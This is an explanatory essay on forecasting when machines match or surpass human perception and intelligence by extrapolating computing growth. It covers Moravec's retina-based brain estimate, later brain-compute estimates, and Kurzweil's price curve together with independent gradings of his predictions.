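# Superhuman machine perception and forecasts from the growth of computing

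## Computing growth, human baselines and the arithmetic of a forecast

For about fifty years, engineers and computer scientists have tried to predict when machines will see, hear or reason better than people by extrapolating the growth of computing power. They estimate how much computing a human ability requires, then use the current power of computers and its growth rate to calculate when computers will reach that level. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the human retina. Later writers have started from the whole brain, or from the computing that went into earlier AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, still lists "compute-centric models" beside expert surveys and prediction markets as a main way of forecasting artificial general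 intelligence (AGI). The review uses AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and puts the central estimates of compute-centric models in the 2030s.

"Compute" means computing resources, measured either as a speed or as a total. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. A forecaster can meaningfully compare an estimate of the brain's speed only with a machine's speed, and an estimate of the total work of training a system only with another total.

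### What is growing

Writers who appeal to "the growth of computing" may have any of several quantities in mind, and these grow at very different rates.

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors, the switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, used data from 1959 to 1964 to project that the number of components per chip would double roughly every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to IEEE's *Moore's Law*, he changed the doubling period in 1975 to about two years, the version people now quote. Our World in Data finds that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than fifty years.

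Whether Moore's law still holds depends on how it is defined. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of chips made from two-dimensional materials, it "no longer governs" the scaling of modern transistors, though the review still uses the two-year doubling as a benchmark for its own young field. Hutcheson, a chip-industry analyst who championed the law for forty years, abandons it in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025). He argues that the cost of a given area of silicon wafer now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If he is right, transistors have stopped getting cheaper, even if the number on each chip keeps growing. A doubling time of two years is therefore a sound historical figure, but for 2026 it is closer to a convention.

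Chips can also get faster without following the transistor count. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that does most AI work, released from 2007 to 2025. Their peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for more precise 32-bit arithmetic, which is faster than Moore's law. Part of the gain came from circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, less precise numbers and bigger chips. Prices roughly doubled every five years. The rate at which data can move between chip and memory doubled only about every 3.4 years, so a program that moves a lot of data may never reach the peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that these rates will last, since designers can halve the precision of the numbers only a limited number of times.

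Forecasting when a human-equivalent machine will become affordable requires a different measure, price-performance, which is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, finds that the price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. With only twelve quarters of data, the 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was also uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. For GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI had found a doubling time of about 2.5 years overall, 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically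 used, and 2.95 years for the top models. A forecaster can therefore defend a doubling time anywhere from 1.7 to nearly 3 years, depending on the period and chips chosen.

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model, has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give a doubling time of five to six months for 2010 to 2024. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Better chips explain only a little of this growth, which comes mostly from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Dividing the fivefold rise by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance leaves a factor of about 3.4, close to the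 3.5-fold yearly rise in training cost that Epoch AI reports.

The last measure, effective compute, also accounts for improvements in software. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, and a threefold saving can be treated as a threefold increase in the machine's size. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying the gains from hardware, spending and algorithms. The algorithmic part is the least certain, and its uncertainty carries over into any estimate of effective compute. Three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, or falls three- to fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues also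 cite a figure of about sixfold from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its 60-fold figure by tracking the model that achieved each level of capability with the least compute, then averaging the trends with subjective weights.

### The crossing time

Let C be present compute, R the compute that the human ability requires, and D the doubling time. After T years, compute has doubled T/D times and stands at C × 2^(T/D). Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

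T = D × log₂(R/C)

Suppose a machine runs at 10^12 operations per second, the ability needs 10^15, and speed doubles every two years. The gap is a factor of 1,000, or just under ten doublings, so machines reach the required speed in about 20 years.

The same thousandfold gap closes at very different dates if the forecaster swaps one measure of growth for another:

| Measure | Recent growth per year | Doubling time | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 | Source of the rate |
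|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.4× | 2 years (historical) | 20 | Our World in Data |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 17 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 4.3 | Epoch AI |
| Effective compute | about 10× | 3.6 months | 3 | Genewein and colleagues |

Even large errors in the two estimates of compute change the forecast date fairly little. If the true requirement is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the date moves later by D × log₂(10), which is 6.6 years at a two-year doubling and 17 months at the recent pace of training compute. Overestimating C by the same factor has the same effect. This is why people have been willing to make such forecasts even though nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much computing a brain does.

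Errors in the doubling time, D, are worse because they scale the whole wait, so the same error shifts a distant date more than a near one. Halving D in the example cuts the wait from 20 years to 10. Epoch's interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years, which reflects only the noise in three years of chip sales, already spreads the crossing over 14 to 23 years.

### What the formula takes for granted

The arithmetic assumes that growth continues at the same rate, but training compute may not keep growing this fast. The leading laboratories can expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips because others still hold much of that supply. Epoch AI expects the laboratories to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a thousandfold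 gain takes 7.5 years, compared with 4.3 years at the present growth rate of training compute. Speeding up production would also be difficult, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Nobody has measured R, the compute required. Forecasters infer it from neurons or from the compute used by a program that does part of the job, and it depends on the method of computing as well as on the ability. If algorithms cut the compute for a task threefold each year, a requirement of 10^15 today falls to about 10^10 after ten years. Effective compute counts this fall in R as a rise in C, the compute available. A forecaster can use either treatment, but lowering the requirement and also using the faster growth rate of effective compute counts the same progress twice.

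The most disputed assumption is that enough compute will produce the ability. A computer as fast as a retina cannot see without a program for seeing. For most of the history of these forecasts, forecasters took that program on faith, or at least trusted programmers to write it. Since about 2020, defenders of the assumption have had stronger support from scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to many trained models, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. In the simplest form, the error equals a × C^(−b), where C is now the compute of the training run and a and b are constants from the fit. If b were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error by about a fifth, and halving the error would take 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times the compute.

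Genewein and colleagues judge such laws highly predictive over a limited range, and they cite cases in which simple versions break down. They consider the growth of compute tractable to forecast, but find it hard to forecast how that growth translates into capability. One difficulty is that prediction error does not directly measure success at a task. Ho and colleagues, who placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, treat a model's score as an S-shaped function of the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty. While the test is far too hard, large gains in capability barely change the score, which then climbs steeply and flattens near the top. Smooth growth in compute can therefore look like years of failure followed by sudden success, and forecasters have little to fit a curve to while scores remain flat.

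### What counts as superhuman perception

A machine may perceive better than people by making fewer errors on the same images. Vision researchers usually test for this. Forecasts of this kind of superiority rely most heavily on the assumption about ability, because more hardware does not by itself make a bad classifier accurate.

Greater speed or volume is much easier to achieve. A camera system that reads number plates no better than an attentive clerk can read far more of them in a day, and once the program exists, it can process ten times as many pictures with ten times the compute. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that merely automating present human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could lead to results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish.

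Machines can also use signals that people cannot detect, such as infrared light or a pattern too faint for the eye. In an example from outside vision, Shah and colleagues say that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has an intuitive understanding of proteins that no person comes near. The interesting claim is about what a machine infers from a signal, since a thermal camera also detects what people cannot see and is not intelligent.

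Whether a machine's error rate is superhuman depends on the human baseline, the score of the people with whom the tester compares it. O'Neill and colleagues write that AI systems match or exceed "the average human being" at image classification. Shah and colleagues set the bar for the general systems they plan for at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. On a hypothetical test, casual volunteers might mislabel 10% of the images, trained labellers 6%, and a panel of specialists who vote on each image 3%. A machine with an error rate of 8% would then be superhuman only if the volunteers were the baseline. A tighter time limit or blurrier pictures could also change the human scores. The answer key contains mistakes too, so even a perfect observer may fall short of full marks.

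The choice of baseline changes the forecast date. Suppose the error on this imaginary test fell with compute at the rate b = 0.1. Going from the labellers' 6% to the panel's 3% would then take about a thousand times more compute, or another 20 years if compute doubled every two years.

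## Moravec's estimate from the retina

People predicted when intelligent machines would arrive before anyone had worked out how fast such machines would have to be. I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he predicted that an "ultra-intelligent machine", one that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive in 1993, give or take ten years. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, but generations don't measure speed, so nobody could have checked halfway whether his prediction was on course.

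Hans Moravec came to the question of speed because his own programs ran too slowly. In the early 1970s he worked on stereo vision, which recovers distance by comparing views from different positions, on a mainframe that ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that the machine was far too slow to do even this in real time, and seeing is only part of what a nervous system does. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. (This is Moravec's version of the dispute, written thirty years later.)

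On McCarthy's view, no curve of computing power could date the arrival of AI, whereas Moravec thought decades of disappointing programs showed mainly that the computers were too slow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) supports his view with the history of the field. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributes this to AI laboratories' budgets, which fell as fast as the price of computing, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

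The timing fits Moravec's view but doesn't rule out McCarthy's, because better methods may explain part of the progress. Moravec himself describes how, over the same years, programmers stopped tuning their programs by hand and let them learn from examples. The idea was old, since Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned how to score positions in the 1950s, but its use spread during this period.

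### The 1998 calculation

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell signals a difference in light across its own small patch of the image, or a change over time, so in effect it detects an edge or a movement. Moravec chose the retina because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did similar work.

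He estimated that the retina makes a million such detections about ten times a second, and that a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each one:

10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

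Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, so it holds only if somebody can write such programs.

The best supercomputers of 1998 managed a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, but he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to do the work of one person. He therefore asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, and his answer was "before 2030". AI researchers had 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million required a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. If computing power doubled every year, as it seemed to be doing then, this would take until 2015 or 2016.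 It would take until 2024 with a doubling every 18 months, and until 2033 with a doubling every two years.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Because the two players were nearly equal, Moravec inferred that Kasparov's brain was only about 1/30 efficient at chess. He found this plausible because chess is so unlike what brains evolved to do.

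This is a weak check, since nobody has measured that efficiency. Moravec obtained 1/30 by dividing one estimate by the other. Had he put the brain at 10^16 operations a second, the same reasoning would have given 1/3,000, which seems no less believable. At most, the match is evidence against a brain figure well below 3 million MIPS, and only if a brain has no way to play chess that takes less computation than Deep Blue's search.

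### How the figure and the date moved

Moravec first compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits, and later used the retina.

| Year | Method | Operations per second | Machine and expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | A million linked chips for a few billion dollars, in about ten years |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer, about 2020 or 2030 |
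| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer, before 2030 |
| 2008 | Retina, scaled up by weight | 10^14 | A personal computer, in 20 or 30 years |

The 1974 plan depended on an effort the size of the Apollo programme, which never came. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* Moravec worked out the retina's 10^9 operations and multiplied by about 10,000, the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina. (With the round numbers he gives in 1998, 100 billion and 100 million, the ratio is only 1,000. It becomes 10,000 if one leaves out the light-sensitive cells, which make up about nine tenths of the retina's total.)

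Moravec later switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A simple count treats a large cell with many connections as equal to a small one with few. The change raised his estimate tenfold, but falling computer prices in the 1990s offset the increase, so his forecast date hardly changed.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's size relative to the retina is also imprecise. In 1998 he describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, the brain would be 30,000 times larger, rather than the 100,000 he uses. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he gives a retina two centimetres across and counts only the tenth of a millimetre that holds processing circuitry. That tissue weighs 0.02 grams, and the brain is 75,000 times heavier. These differences change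 the forecast date by no more than a few years.

The slowdown in his forecast matters more. Around 2000 Moravec wrote that 1999 personal computers were a million times too weak, and he expected the gap to close in two or three decades at the current pace. By 2008 the gap had shrunk to a factor of 10,000, but he still expected closing it to take 20 or 30 years. The first forecast implies that computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, and the second implies every 18 to 27 months. He now expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

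### Does the retina stand for the brain?

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec calls his scaling "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The scaling assumes, as he writes in *Ripples and Puddles*, that neurons elsewhere in the brain do about as much computation as those in the visual system.

Markus Meister, who studies the retina at Caltech, doesn't consider it particularly simple compared with other neural circuits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), he mentions its hundred or so cell types and intricate wiring. He is sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to estimate the computing needed to match the brain, but as an upper limit, because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent a single variable and a computer need not copy that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar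 argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He reasons that evolution has probably optimised low-level tasks such as edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought, so the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, should have more redundancy to remove than the retina.

Stephen Baccus, who models the retina at Stanford, is less sure. Asked whether neurons in the cortex would take about as much computation to model as those in the retina, he answers "maybe" in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). He thinks comparing them by volume might work. But a cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, and signals loop back and forth between regions of the cortex, while in the retina they run mostly one way. With so much feedback, timing may matter to the millisecond. The retina also seems to learn much less than other circuits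 do, by Meister's account, though it adapts to light.

Moravec's estimate may also be too low for the retina itself. His 100 instructions are enough for an edge or motion detector of the sort robots used in the 1990s, which may do much less than a ganglion cell. Baccus and his colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how ganglion cells fire when the eye sees natural scenes. It needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's output. Cells can share most of the network, so predicting the output of 2,500 cells takes only about 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP. Covering a million cells with 400 such networks would take 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 9,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives about 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain.

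I would not replace Moravec's number with that one.

Baccus expects that a simpler network would be enough if it used some of the retina's mechanisms. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, treats estimates from such networks as very weak evidence. A close match to the retina's output also doesn't guarantee a match to its function. The network's predictions correlate with a cell's response 85 to 90% as well as the cell's responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus correlate with one another, but Baccus points out that a model could miss a tiger hiding in the bushes and lose very little correlation.

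### Other estimates, and what they do to the date

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He gives most weight to a different method, which estimates how much computing it takes to model the brain's signalling well enough to perform the same tasks. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

Much of that range comes from the choice of neuron model. The simplest model, which adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, needs one operation every 10 milliseconds, or 10^13 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. A model that reproduces more realistic firing patterns needs 13 operations per millisecond, for a total of about 10^15 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents behind each nerve impulse, need 120 operations every tenth of a millisecond, for a total of about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that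 this last figure is higher than necessary. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, consider the harder task of copying a brain by simulating its parts. Grace (2015) reports their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. Simulating neurons as a network of firing units would take 10^18 FLOP/s, adding the cells' detailed electrical behaviour would raise this to 10^22, and adding their chemistry would raise it to 10^25. These figures don't contradict Moravec's, because he wanted a program that does what the brain does by any efficient means.

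The formula from the previous section converts each estimate into a delay. The table compares the estimates with Moravec's 10^14, counting one instruction as one FLOP. Under Grace's conversion, 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is less than two doublings below 10^14. The two doubling times are Epoch AI's recent figure for the price-performance of AI chips and its older figure for graphics processors.

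| Estimate | FLOP/s | Shift if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years | Shift if it doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 6 years earlier | 8 years earlier |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 6 years later | 8 years later |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 17 years later | 25 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing units | 10^18 | 23 years later | 33 years later |
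| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | 45 years later | 66 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10^25 | 62 years later | 91 years later |

Moravec's date moves by 23 to 33 years across Carlsmith's plausible range for the computation needed to match the brain. That is a long time for a personal plan, but a small shift given that nobody knows the amount of computation to within a factor of 10,000. If a machine has to copy the brain's chemistry, Moravec's date would be off by most of a lifetime or more.

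### The hardware of 2026

NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for desktop computers, has a peak speed of about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA launched it in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Shops have often charged much more, and the price doesn't include the computer the card needs. Even so, Moravec's forecast of speed and price came true, or very nearly, within the period he gave. In 2020, Carlsmith priced about the same nominal speed, in less precise arithmetic, at about $10,000.

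Memory has not grown as fast as processing speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total, and was reassured that computers had always had about one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of his figure. Disks can hold that much data, but no desktop computer can read all of it once a second. Carlsmith warns that a machine with enough FLOP/s may still lack the memory, or fast enough access to it, to match a brain.

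The $1,000 threshold was also oddly strict. Grace calculates that a $1,000 brain working a 40-hour week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, far below any wage, and she expects someone to build a human-equivalent machine once it costs about $1 million. By her figures, hardware matching Moravec's estimate for the brain became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009 and cost about $3 an hour in 2015. She concludes that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

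### Whether ability came with it

In 2008 Moravec said it would count against his view if computers had the power to match a whole brain but robots still lacked particular human or animal skills, because brains must then have some ability that computers lack. He also expected that by 2010, robots with 20,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. A few high-end desktop computers had already reached 50,000 MIPS when he wrote, but no such all-round household robot was on sale in 2010, so hardware was clearly not the only thing missing.

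Supercomputers provide a second test. In a 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second that year, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. Moravec's view already allowed for this. In the 1970s he had hoped for a giant machine built for AI, but by the mid-1980s he thought even an AI supercomputer unlikely. He expected AI to advance when cheap computers gave its researchers enough power at a price they could afford. This defence makes the forecast depend on researchers' budgets as well as on chip performance, and their spending has since grown enormously.

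The systems that now converse, write programs and describe pictures came from that spending, not from programming a $1,000 computer. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One machine at Moravec's 10^14 operations a second would need about 160,000 years to do that much computation. Finishing in 100 days would take 580,000 such machines running at full speed.

Moravec foresaw the separation of training from use. He imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, learning from large sets of examples and passing the results to every robot sold. At that ratio the same training run would take 160 years. In an older example from Carlsmith, an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and about 10^19, a billion times more, to train. Once someone else has trained a modest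 language model, a card like the RTX 5090 can run it at home.

So Moravec was right that AI needed far more computing than McCarthy supposed, but his one-brain machine was the wrong unit for measuring how much. Abilities also arrived in a less tidy order than he expected. He pictured machine ability as a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines could hold a conversation, which belongs near the top of that landscape, before they had the dexterity for household tasks.

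### Bostrom's step to superintelligence

Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as a lower bound and extended the argument beyond human-level intelligence to an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10^17 operations a second. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. They did so on time, with Japan's Fugaku running at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s by 2020.

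For the software he relied on neuroscience, and offered "a wild guess" that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them in fifteen years. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after, for three reasons. Faster chips alone would make a human-level program think twice as fast after 18 months, programs could copy skills from one another without repeating the training, and AI systems would help design their successors. His paper outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

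## Kurzweil's price curve

Moravec mostly assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its current rate. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and taking dictation, believes the rate keeps rising. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and argues for it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), published between the two books, plots the speed that $1,000 bought, after inflation, for 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines span five technologies: the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000. It was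 therefore growing exponentially long before integrated circuits, the only technology that Moore's law describes.

Kurzweil explains the acceleration by feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. He assumes that price-performance is proportional to what engineers know, and that their knowledge grows in proportion to price-performance. Those assumptions give an ordinary exponential. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so more and more computers contribute to the knowledge. Now the growth rate rises exponentially too, and the curve becomes a double exponential. (The simplified formula in the essay contains a slip, and gives a growth rate that rises by only a fixed amount each year.) The curve he fits to the machines is a true double exponential:

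calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2049. To see how much the acceleration matters, start two quantities at one doubling a year, and let the growth rate of the second rise as it does on Kurzweil's curve:

| Years | Exponential | Double exponential |
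|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 1,600-fold |
| 25 | 34 million-fold | 640 million-fold |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15-fold | 5.7 × 10^20-fold |

The difference is small after one decade and enormous after five decades. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), Kurzweil said that information technology doubles its power every year and would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, not 25, so he was already counting on the acceleration.

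### One brain, all brains and 2045

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Ten billion such brains, his round number for humanity, would perform 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 will buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023 and all of humanity's around 2049. He predicts that one cent will buy the same amounts around 2037 and 2059.

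The 2005 book lowers the estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^16 calculations per second and brings the first date forward to about 2020. It also predicts that the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for technological change too fast for unaided people to follow, will come in 2045. He reasons that $1,000 will by then buy about 10^26 calculations per second, and that if the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, one year's purchases will have a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

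The other famous date, 2029, depends on software. Kurzweil accepts that fast enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and he would prefer to get the software by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its design. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he expects the software of intelligence to be "largely mastered" by 2029, when an average personal computer would match 1,000 brains. His claims for that year vary in strength. In the 2005 book, computers pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him making a much stronger claim, that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

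*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's forecast dates of 2029 and 2045. Its main change to the arithmetic is a lower working figure for the brain, about 10^14 operations a second, the same as Moravec's. This reduced the computing power required by six or seven doublings, which Kurzweil needed to keep his dates because prices had not followed his curve.

### The curve after 2001

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, still described price-performance growth as smooth and doubly exponential over 110 years. By his formula, the doubling time would be about 11 months by 2023. Epoch AI estimates overall doubling times of 1.7 years for recent AI chips and about 2.5 years for older graphics processors. Growth has continued, but more slowly than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported for 2000.

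In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and reached 1.1 × 10^13, less than a thousandth of the predicted speed. The next table makes a similar comparison with the RTX 5090, the 2025 graphics card from the previous section, which does about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $1,000 in 1998 money.

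| What $1,000 buys | Kurzweil's curve | Growth stays at the curve's rate for 2000 | Doubling every 1.7 years from the 2025 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain (2 × 10^16) | 2023 | 2028 | 2038 |
| All human brains (2 × 10^26) | 2049 | 2068 | 2094 |

Kurzweil has a partial defence, because he says that his figures from 2000 onward count the simple operations of a neural network, which he expected to cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones. Specialised AI chips now gain speed in roughly this way, by using simpler operations. If we credit the card with the full factor of 100, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2027, close to his date. The date for all human brains would still fall in the 2080s, later than he predicted.

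Kurzweil's explanation is no better supported than his curve. In his model, rising expenditure makes price-performance improve faster. But spending on the largest training runs has grown far faster than the price-performance of chips, so most of the extra money bought more chips.

Luu argues in *Futurist predictions* that a forecaster could have known this around 2000. At the time, semiconductor engineers expected the faster-than-Moore growth of the 1990s to be temporary, because smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and undergraduate courses taught this. Luu thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what produced it.

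### The record on dated predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019, so readers can check Kurzweil's method on more than hardware. He has graded his own predictions at least twice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. By October 2010 he counted 147 predictions from the same book, with 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

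Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded in random order on a five-point scale from true to false, allowing two years' grace. Armstrong told them to give vague wording no benefit of the doubt, but not to penalise trivial predictions. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to grade. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

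| Grader | Sample | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009, 531 judgments | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Almost the same statements, 204 judgments | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements for 2019, 3,078 judgments | 24% | 67% |

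Luu's own check gave 7%, but it used a different sample, the Wikipedia list that an admiring article had cited to support the 86% figure.

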